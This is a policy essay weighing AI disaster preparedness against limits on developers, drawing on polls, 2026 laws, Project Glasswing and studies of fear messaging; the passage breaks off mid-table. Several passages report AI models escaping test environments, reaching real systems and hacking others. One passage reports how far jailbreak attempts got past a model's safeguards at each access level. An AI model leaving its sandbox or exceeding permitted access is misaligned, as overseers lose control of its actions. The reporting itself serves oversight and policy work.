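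More patient people allocated more to preparedness, but living through a disaster made no clear difference. This is weak evidence against the hope that one serious AI incident will make the public enthusiastic about preparing for the next, though officials may react differently.

Bechtel and Mannino also asked about a local dam that would cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million and prevent about $20 million of flood damage. Support fell as the price rose. Republicans were about half a point less favourable to the dam than Democrats on a ten-point scale, so their relative support for adaptation in the later experiment may not extend to a specific public project with a price.

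The two studies are compatible because people value preparedness when a survey makes them think about it, but elections rarely make them think about it. Healy and Malhotra suggest that journalists cover dramatic rescues and ignore routine preparation, but they had no news coverage data to test this. Campaigners may therefore find that a preparedness plan passes with little opposition but later loses its funding without much protest.

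### What the AI polls ask

No published poll appears to have asked the same people about both preparing for AI disasters and limiting AI developers. The closest is AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 American adults conducted from September 24 to 28. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly.

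The poll also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten respondents called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Keeping AI under human control is the closest of these goals to prevention, and protecting workers is a form of adaptation, so prevention and adaptation roughly tied. This isn't a good test, though, because respondents could call every goal important, and an official could claim to be keeping AI under human control by writing either a law against dangerous training runs or a plan for shutting down an escaped model.

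Researchers could easily add a better comparison to a survey they already repeat. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, breaks down answers by party for about 1,300 adults in February and March and about as many in June and July.

Other polls show that support for slowing AI is broad and fairly steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives the exact share as 63% in February, with 2% saying too slowly and 16% unsure. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development to racing China.

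The exact wording limits what a campaigner can claim. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the government "is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not". In March, 74% said it was not, up from 69% a year earlier. But "the use of AI" covers schools, hiring and deepfakes, and many of those people may never have thought about training frontier models and could want a good deal of adaptation.

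Polls also differ on whether people want a slowdown or a stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Yet Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for a campaign group, found that just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause. Presumably, some people who want slower development will support a pause when a pollster offers one. Krueger's proposal to permanently dismantle the chip industry goes well beyond either a slowdown or a pause.

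Most people in the Bryson Gillette survey expected companies to develop advanced AI anyway. This shows that many people can expect something and still want the government to stop it. The survey can't show whether support would have been higher if they had thought a pause would work.

Campaign groups produce some of the most striking figures. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found 86% support for a guaranteed off switch and only 16% for overriding state AI laws, the least popular proposal it tested. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a poll in which 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, preferred a candidate who backs regulating AI because its risks are so large. The summary suggests that the question included that reason, which would have steered people towards the answer. The independent polls point the same way, so there is little doubt about the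 direction of public opinion, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

Like the kill switch in the House bill, an off switch is part preparedness and part prevention, so its popularity doesn't show which of the two is easier to sell. It suggests that people like the idea of being able to stop a dangerous system, perhaps more than they like any general policy of slowing down.

Distrust of government could hurt both kinds of proposal, since someone who thinks the government can't regulate a company may also doubt that it can manage an emergency. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that most people in every age group had doubts, though Republicans were divided. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

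### The politics of limits in 2026

Limits on AI development gained some unusual backers in 2026. On July 28, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down, which is a way of preparing to prevent a catastrophe.

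In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. His competitors Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. A company whose new model was much stronger than the last would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so the plan falls far short of what Krueger wants.

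David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The charge fits the plan's outside testing better than its waiting period. Anthropic can afford testing more easily than a new competitor could, but a waiting period would bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

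The bill from Lieu and Moran would create the kill switch. A 2025 bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would ban companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national pause on building data centres. None of these proposals has become law, and in October the executives planning for a public revolt saw no chance of regulation passing.

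So defenders of preparedness are right that Washington resists limits, even limits that most voters and several AI companies support. The Trump administration is a good example of a government that accepted preparedness while rejecting regulation. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, told agencies to remove rules that hold AI back. The White House would not consider Amodei's proposed power to block training, but the plan recommended that the government prepare its response to AI incidents and that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

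Voters had a more direct say on November 3, when towns and counties held referendums on data centres. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in almost all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

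The campaigns focused far more on electricity bills, water and air pollution than on dangerous models. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their own area and 21% supported them, and it linked the scrutiny to energy costs and local impact. The votes show that people will turn out for limits on the AI industry when they expect its burdens to fall on them, but not that they would vote for a treaty. A company that loses a site in one county can also look elsewhere, so the measures may do little to slow AI unless they spread much further.

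### What has become law

Passing a law is a harder test of political support than doing well in a poll. Several recent laws in the United States and Europe deal with advanced AI or with harm from its use.

| Law | What it does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lets the European Commission ask a company to withdraw a general-purpose model | Release |
| Take It Down Act, United States, 2025 | Makes online platforms remove intimate images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request | After the harm |
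| SB 53, California, 2025 | Makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office | Development and response |
| RAISE Act, New York, signed in 2025 | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Development and response |
| Illinois audit law, 2026 | Has auditors check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks | Development |

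The Take It Down Act, a remedy in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, is the best example of an adaptation measure that won political support. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate without opposition. The victims it was meant to help were easy to picture, and it required a few companies to act rather than thousands of schools or police forces.

Every law in the table puts the main duty on companies, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's account better than the claim that preparedness is easier to pass. The state laws are mild, since they require disclosure, reporting or audits and don't let any official stop a training run. But they regulate developers, and they passed in states where the industry lobbied hard. California's law also helps with preparedness, because an emergency office that receives incident reports has some chance of responding to the next incident.

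Measures that would need public money have done worse. Kapoor and Narayanan could not point to any concrete federal action even on proposals that both sides of their debate support, such as transparency and auditing. The closest they found to federal work on resilience was a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination on cyber risks. In autumn 2025 Congress even let an established preparedness law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lapse for six weeks. The act protects companies from lawsuits when they share details of attacks with the government and with one another. It had support from both parties and from industry, but it expired during an unrelated budget dispute.

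Private money has filled part of the gap, including OpenAI's promised $1 billion for cyberdefence, but a company can withdraw its support more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Anyone considering dropping a demand for limits because preparedness would be easier to win should first find out who would pay for preparedness in its third and fourth years. If nobody has agreed to pay, limits may be no harder to win, and most voters support them.

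## Tie preparedness measures to prevention

Campaigners who can win only a response plan can still influence what goes into it. Planners can write one so that carrying it out makes prevention more likely, or at least doesn't hinder it. They often don't, probably because they are also the people who will have to deal with the damage.

### A bank plan that leaves the developer out

Suppose a financial regulator asks its staff for a one-page plan for an AI-driven attack on banks. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw, since fixed, in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. The model also built an attack that would let a criminal forge the certificates that prove a website belongs to a bank, so customers would see a fake site that looked genuine. The same model helped a bank stop a fraudulent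 $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email and made spoof phone calls.

The staff might write this:

1. A bank that detects an attack phones the regulator's duty officer within an hour.
2. The duty officer gets the banks, the police and the phone companies onto one call within two hours.
3. Banks hold large transfers until an employee has reached the customer on a known number.
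4. Branches keep enough cash for three days.
5. The regulator tells the public which services are down and how it protects deposits.
6. Software suppliers issue a fix, and banks install it within 48 hours.
7. A month later, the banks and the regulator review what happened and update the plan.

Every line of the plan would reduce losses, and none includes a forecast of catastrophe. But the plan gives tasks only to the banks, their suppliers and the authorities. If the criminals used a commercial AI model, its developer could go on offering the same service throughout the attack, and the review would change only the banks' procedures. The plan treats AI-driven attacks as if nobody could prevent them, though it never calls them inevitable.

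Preparedness measures can involve the developer through triggers that oblige someone to stop, time limits that make defenders use a delay, incident reports that lead to new rules on development, and separate budgets for prevention and preparedness. Each has some precedent in AI, and each can fail in its own way.

### Triggers, and how a company rewrote one

A trigger for stronger protections works best when doubt is enough to set it off. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that Anthropic strengthened its protections when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company hadn't shown that the model had crossed the relevant danger threshold, but it couldn't clearly rule that out. If its policy had required proof, the model would have launched with weaker protections.

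The best-documented failure also comes from Anthropic, which in February 2026 revised its safety policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to others. The policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called the change more evidence that society isn't prepared. He feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which the risk rises gradually and never reaches a clear point for stopping.

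The objection that companies can ignore or rewrite triggers is correct, at least for voluntary triggers. Twenty companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits. By December 2025 eight of them had published no framework. OpenAI did pause under its trigger in August 2026, but promised at about the same time to revise the document that contains it.

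Anthropic's reason was more than an excuse, though, and Amodei's call in September for an industry-wide slowdown fits it. A company that won't stop alone might still promise to stop if its closest rivals do, and a law can bind them all at once. Legislators can weaken a law too, but they have to do it in public and over objections, while a company can change its policy by publishing a new version.

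Existing laws only partly solve the problem. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the developers write their own thresholds. The maximum fine is $1 million, about as much revenue as OpenAI made every 20 minutes in the second quarter.

### Time limits and Project Glasswing

Delay protects people only if they use the extra time. A useful time limit includes a list of work to be done, a date for checking it, and a decision about what happens if the work isn't finished. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be more useful with such a list.

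The largest trial of delay so far is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which began on April 7. Anthropic had found that its model Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first.

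In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic expected many rivals to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. Fadilpašić's *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (2026) reported that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a similar warning that month.

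The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, by Anthropic's count. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two versions before. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and counts the flaws they found, whether or not they were fixed.

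Fixing flaws went much more slowly, especially in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Fixes took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports.

By November people were arguing about how bad the backlog was. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records. Only 217 were marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this count against Anthropic's dashboard, which shows 629 fixes because it also counts fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. He also pointed out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft repair in their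 own products.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the dashboard figure as 421 in early September. So maintainers made about 208 fixes in those two months, far more than 15. But Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings over the same period, and the backlog grew on either count.

Many of the findings may not matter much. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had used. The fixes may have come in time, or the flaws may never have interested attackers. Security specialist Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

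Anthropic (2026) conceded on October 8 that it and its partners "haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Four weeks later, Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, reported that a forthcoming OpenAI model had produced 948 ways of taking full control of a Linux machine, and a patch for each flaw, in one $1.2 million run, or under $1,300 per attack. Five months before this report, Anthropic had forecast that many rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months, so at least one seems to have done so early. The delay seems to have helped organisations with paid security staff a good deal, and volunteers much less.

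Glasswing also lacked part of what a time limit needs, because Anthropic didn't say what share of flaws defenders had to fix before it would widen access. The company promised a public report within 90 days and delivered one in half that time, but it made release depend on its own safeguards.

In October Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced the single group of partners with three levels of access for vetted security teams. On one set of 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 stopped every attempt by an ordinary user at the first prompt. They stopped 46 attempts by teams with the most basic access and none by teams at the next level, who completed 34 of the tasks. The arrangement has no end date, so it works as a form of nonproliferation, and it depends on how well Anthropic vets applicants.

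Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, sets a stricter deadline. Under its new policy, it will publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not, and will cut that to 30 days in 2028 (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). The deadline puts pressure on the software's maker, which can avoid embarrassment by fixing the flaw in time. The same rule would be a mistake for a dangerous model, because releasing it on day 90 would hurt the hospitals and banks that hadn't finished their repairs without hurting the developer. When a model's deadline passes, the sensible default is to keep it restricted until somebody decides otherwise.

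### Incident reports that change the rules

Several governments now want quick reports of AI incidents. California allows 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. These deadlines help emergency services, but they help prevention only if whoever receives the report must then reconsider what developers are allowed to do.

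Anthropic has shown how an incident report can lead to changes in testing. Its *Security* page lists a July 2026 account of three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems, along with what the company was changing. Ten weeks later the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests the July changes hadn't been enough.

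The weakness is that Anthropic alone wrote the report, judged how serious the incidents were and chose the remedy. Eight weeks after that July report, OpenAI halted training because its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites. The causes may have been different, but a regulator that had read Anthropic's report could have asked every developer to check its test environments.

The other difficulty is getting companies to report honestly. Zhang and colleagues recommend the "blameless postmortem", an engineering practice in which investigators look for the causes of a failure without punishing the people involved. The European code similarly does not treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. But a company that expects its report to bring restrictions only on itself will still be tempted to keep quiet. A new rule that binds all developers removes much of that temptation,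 because it does not put the company that reported at a disadvantage to its rivals.

### Separate budgets

When a programme combines two kinds of work and only one has a ready supplier, the other can fall behind, as fixing flaws did in Glasswing. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model, which mostly paid for finding flaws, and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations, which were meant to help maintainers respond. Even if all $4 million had gone on handling the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received by November, that would have been less than $800 per report.

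Finding and fixing flaws are both adaptation, so no money left prevention in this case. But prevention could lose money the same way in a government fund for "AI safety and resilience". Firms that sell security tools and backup systems know how to apply for grants, and few organisations can test a frontier model. The Pandemic Fund's remit included prevention, but no share was reserved for it, and most of the first grants went elsewhere. A law could give the emergency office and the model-testing office separate appropriations and forbid transfers between them.

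This protects the division of the money but not the total. A legislature can cut the testing budget the following year and point to the emergency budget as proof that it takes AI seriously. Separate budgets also don't create more specialists. The people who can test a model for hacking ability are mostly the people an emergency office would want during an attack, so two well-funded offices may just bid up their salaries.

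### The coordination gap

All these measures need several organisations to act together, and Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that those organisations have little incentive to prepare to do so. In his view, AI companies' policies concentrate on prevention, such as tests before release and limits on use, and implicitly assume that it will work. If prevention fails, no company, bank or regulator knows what the others will do.

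This looks like the opposite of crowding out, since response is the neglected side here. Mengesha doesn't want to take anything from prevention, which he thinks still deserves priority for existential risk. He asks where additional effort would achieve the most. He does write of "inevitable failures", but he is referring to accidents, and his argument depends only on the premise that even very reliable prevention sometimes fails.

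He explains the neglect mostly in economic terms. A company that slows down or keeps staff on standby pays the full cost, while hospitals, banks and competitors share the benefit, so each company waits for another to pay. A company that hasn't said what it would do in an emergency also keeps more room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Good triggers are hard to set, because false alarms create pressure to relax them, while lenient triggers let harm build up unnoticed. Without steady funding, the monitoring behind them declines into occasional checks.

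Uncertainty about what other people will do makes this worse. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which players who wanted to cooperate stopped investing in prevention when they didn't know where the dangerous threshold lay. Players who doubt that others will contribute have less reason to contribute themselves.

He proposes that companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies exchange their "if-then" plans before any crisis. Each would disclose what would make it act, what it would then do, and how it would decide. For example, a developer might plan to give banks 60 days with a dangerous new model before releasing it, while the banks plan to replace their payment software within 120 days of a warning. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, but by comparing them early, the parties can find the 60-day gap while they still have time to close it, by lengthening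 the delay or speeding up the work.

A public authority would run the exchange through what Mengesha calls a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Participants would file plans in a standard form, with dates and committed resources, and the authority would check them for gaps and contradictions. Detailed plans could stay confidential. Those who filed good plans might get easier access to government contracts or public computing. To discourage companies from ignoring their triggers, participants might also post a bond and lose it if their declared trigger was met and they did nothing.

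Nobody has tried this for AI. Mengesha points to nuclear safety, where a shared scale for rating accidents saves governments from arguing about words in a crisis, and to the international health rules that require countries to report outbreaks within set times. He also says his registry could fail if companies file plans they can't carry out or treat filing as preparation, or if the industry influences the choice of scenarios. He thinks a version with a few willing participants and regular drills would still be better than waiting for a global agreement.

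The exchange could also make it easier for companies to race. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has said it may lower its required safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without them. This is the kind of public if-then plan he wants, except that it relaxes protection. If three companies filed similar clauses, one company's lapse could allow the others to lower their safeguards too. The authority would need to search the filings for such chains and ask the companies for a different response to a rival's lapse, such as alerting the regulator.

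### China's emergency system and American proposals

China has formally made AI part of its emergency management. Under its emergency law, Zhang and colleagues explain, officials first try to prevent and prepare for emergencies, then watch for early signs, then respond, and finally rebuild. In February 2025 the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A national standards committee, TC260, later issued guidelines for generative AI emergencies, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity.

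Zhang and colleagues want to build frontier safety policies, in which developers commit in advance to safeguards at set danger thresholds, into the first two phases. They compare their idea of preparedness to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so most of what they propose is prevention. China could require these policies through its existing approval process, in which companies must register public-facing generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them. Regulators could withhold approval unless a company had a safety policy and its model passed tests for dangerous capabilities. The regulator would then control the thresholds, and a company couldn't drop them as Anthropic dropped its pause.

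The current assessment isn't designed for this. It covers 31 risks, mainly in areas such as content, discrimination and individual rights. In a February 2024 draft, the committee also asked developers to watch for models that copy themselves or help make weapons, and Zhang and colleagues want the committee to return to the subject. The process is also hard to check from outside. In one survey, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. The state also invests in AI and buys it, which may make refusal awkward. And because the assessment comes before public release, a model that a company used only internally might never be assessed.

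Chinese regulators can act quickly against a product already in use. Early in 2026, many companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Officials warned that it might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important data, and central regulators soon restricted it in state-owned firms and government agencies. The restriction applied to organisations using the agent, not to developers of AI agents.

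RAND's protocols for loss of control cover detecting, escalating and containing an incident. RAND researchers are also asking which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system. If they conclude that none could, that finding would be an argument for prevention. A government that pays for such planning could require the planners to publish what they found to be impossible.

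The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, has focused on organisations that adopt AI. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky urge operators of critical infrastructure to build in safeguards now, before they depend on AI so heavily that reversing course costs too much. They note that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks since they began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s. Because dependence grows with use, operators should refuse risky uses of AI before installing it.

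Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank, where a failing model might send someone an unneeded fraud alert, with a water utility, where the pipes might run dry. The contrast is fair for accidental failures. A deliberate attack on banks, with forged certificates and false phone calls, could do far more damage than an unneeded alert.

### The bank plan again

With the four devices and an exchange of plans, the regulator's page would keep its seven lines and gain five. The figures are invented.

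8. If investigators find that a commercial AI model did a substantial part of the attack, its developer switches off the relevant ability within 24 hours for everyone except verified defenders. The regulator allows it back once outside testers have tried and failed to repeat the attack.
9. Before releasing a model with greater hacking ability, a developer gives it to banks and their software suppliers for 90 days. On day 60 they report how many of the serious flaws they have fixed. If the share is below 80%, the regulator can extend the wait.
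10. The banks and the developer report on an attack within 72 hours. Within 60 days the regulator either changes its rules for developers or publishes its reasons for leaving them alone.
11. A levy on banks pays for drills and backups. A separate levy on developers pays for outside testing and for the maintainers of shared software.
12. Everyone files an if-then plan in advance, and they rehearse together twice a year, including the switch-off in line 8.

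In the first few hours of an attack, the banks would do the same things under either version. The versions differ from the next day, when the developer also has to act, and they still differ after the banks have recovered, because the regulator owes the public an answer about the model.

Glasswing's record suggests that line 9 would be the hardest to keep. Maintainers had fixed about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them halfway through a 90-day period, so they would probably have missed a target of 80%. A regulator that could extend the wait only once would then have to allow a release with most of the flaws still unfixed, while one that could extend it without limit could block the model indefinitely. Counting only flaws in software that banks use would make the target more realistic, and line 11 would pay for some of the labour that maintainers lack.

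Line 8 has no effect if the criminals ran a downloadable model on their own computers, because no company could switch it off. Investigators may also need weeks to work out which model was involved. A developer could reasonably object to a suspension if its safeguards were good and the criminals were unusually skilled, so the regulator should present it as a safety measure, like grounding a type of aircraft, rather than a penalty.

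The longer plan is also harder to get adopted. Banks and their regulator could agree on most of the first seven lines among themselves, but lines 8, 9 and 11 require either the developers' consent or a new law. Line 10 is much easier to adopt, because even a regulator with no power to change the rules for developers could commit to publishing, within 60 days of an attack, what it thinks the developer should have done.

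## Write the message and test it

A regulator that adopts either version of the bank plan still has to announce it, and far more people will see the announcement than the plan. Even with all twelve lines in place, a press release that began "when AI criminals empty your account" might persuade readers that nobody can stop the criminals. The regulator can easily change the wording and can test it fairly cheaply.

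### Why a warning can make people look away

The best-known theory of frightening messages is the Extended Parallel Process Model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*. People who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they don't respond. If it seems serious, they ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). Frightened people who believe both try to control the danger, while the rest try to control their fear. People trying to control their fear may avoid the subject, reject the message or play down the threat, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a recent study of students that uses the model.

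Saying "when it happens" about AI makes the threat seem more certain and prevention less useful. Someone who believes an attack will come whatever anyone decides has little reason to ask a legislator to limit developers, but still has reason to want hospital generators. So the model predicts that the phrase would reduce support for prevention more than support for preparedness. A message that presents catastrophe as certain and recommends nothing would be the worst.

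Researchers have argued for decades about how well this works. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think fear provokes defensiveness and helps only in rare cases, and supporters who think it improves attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, a tetanus flipchart with frightening content did no better than one without it.

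The most direct evidence on fatalism comes from the pandemic. In *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, about 850 people answered questions about how inevitable the virus's spread seemed and whether they intended to support measures against it. More fatalistic people intended to give less support, and the correlation was very strong (−0.78, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). But this may be because people who disliked the restrictions convinced themselves that restrictions were useless.

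The same study compared an optimistic message, a fatalistic one and no message. The optimistic message raised support by 0.21 standard deviations, and the fatalistic one made no difference. If messages about AI work the same way, a fatalistic announcement may do little harm by itself, but it misses a chance to raise support.

Research on climate messages offers more evidence about gloom, though gloom isn't quite the same as fatalism. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message designed to arouse negative emotions made people 12.1% more willing to share climate information on social media, the biggest gain of any message. But it lowered support for climate policies among people who began with low or moderate belief in climate change. It also seemed to reduce the number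 of trees people earned for a charity by doing a tedious task. Tiredness may partly explain this, because the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete.

Fatalism can also grow as people learn more. *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition* followed a group of citizens as they studied how to cut emissions to net zero, and found that many became more pessimistic. The researchers suspected that participants thought only the state could achieve this and didn't trust it to, but the group was too small to test that explanation. In *Intersection Between Eco-Anxiety and Lexical Labels*, a study of Spanish-language digital media, 29% of user responses about climate change were catastrophic or fatalistic. This shows that the attitude is common, but it doesn't show what causes it.

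### Experiments on messages about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a claim much like crowding out, made by critics who said that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In three experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw either five headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or no headlines.

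The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the next, larger experiment. People can apparently worry about catastrophe and immediate harms at the same time. But the headlines described dangers rather than plans, so the experiments don't show how people react to hearing about preparations.

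Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, came closer to answering that question. Johanna gave each of 1,200 Americans a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce the risk, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised the share who rated the risk of extinction "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

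All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency. The hopeful article had the highest average, but its lead over the other two could easily have been chance. Its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work, which fits Witte's model. Johanna advises caution in interpreting the results because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles may explain the results.

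In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which in each set were the most and least compelling. Of six themes, jobs and children scored highest and existential risk lowest. They concluded that campaigners can't effectively engage the public on existential risk. That goes too far, because a ranking shows which messages people prefer, not whether the least popular ones change their minds. The two experiments with control groups found that messages about existential risk change some opinions. The ranking is a better guide to how a message should begin, which is with a harm that readers can picture in their own lives.

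A real incident may make catastrophe seem more plausible than an expert's warning does. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August in which people registered their reactions as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second replaced them with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Catastrophe then seemed plausible to people who had earlier dismissed it as conjecture. The firm also changed other parts of the script and gives no figures, so the result is promising but doesn't measure the effect of the incident itself.

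Participants in the first round supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Second-round participants were also open to specific measures, such as a kill switch and mandatory incident reports, but some liberals doubted that the rules would work. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. In Witte's terms, she accepted the threat but doubted the response.

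How soon a threat is predicted to arrive seems to matter less than one might expect. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Anil Menon and a co-author, Zhang, told some Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, others 2030 and others 2060. Those given the early date were not significantly more alarmed. Campaigners might therefore gain little by saying that an attack is due next year, though attacks on hospitals may alarm people differently from job losses.

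The largest effects come from *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They built a program that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event, and compared writing that story with reading an expert's story on the same subject and with using the program to write about something unrelated. For cuts to science funding, the personal story raised support for funding by 0.16 standard deviations compared with the expert's story and by 0.10 compared with unrelated writing, though the 0.10 difference could be due to chance. For a cyberattack on satellites, the gains were 0.54 and 0.67 standard deviations.

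On both subjects, people who knew less about the issue tended to change their minds more. AI-assisted attacks on hospitals are probably as unfamiliar as attacks on satellites, so attitudes to them may also be easy to change. But spending several minutes writing about one's own life is a much stronger treatment than reading a short public notice. Ashkinaze and colleagues also changed their questions between the two experiments, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

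### One message, four versions

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a sensible order of work. Its researchers listed what a message needed to achieve, brainstormed ways to do it, and showed the drafts to an advisory group of experts and partner organisations. They then refined the drafts and tested them. The research involved 8,255 people overall.

For a preparedness message, the task is to get people to take a danger seriously without concluding that nobody can prevent it. Suppose that every version begins with these two sentences:

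"New AI models can find weak points in the computers that run hospitals. Criminals could use these models to shut down a hospital's systems for days."

And every version ends with this one:

"You can write to your representative about this today."

Only the middle changes.

| Version | Middle of the message |
|---|---|
| Prevention only | We can make such attacks much rarer. The law should keep a new model off the market until independent testers have tried and failed to misuse it this way. |
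| Preparedness, "when" | When it happens, hospitals must be ready. The government should pay for backup systems and train staff to treat patients without computers. |
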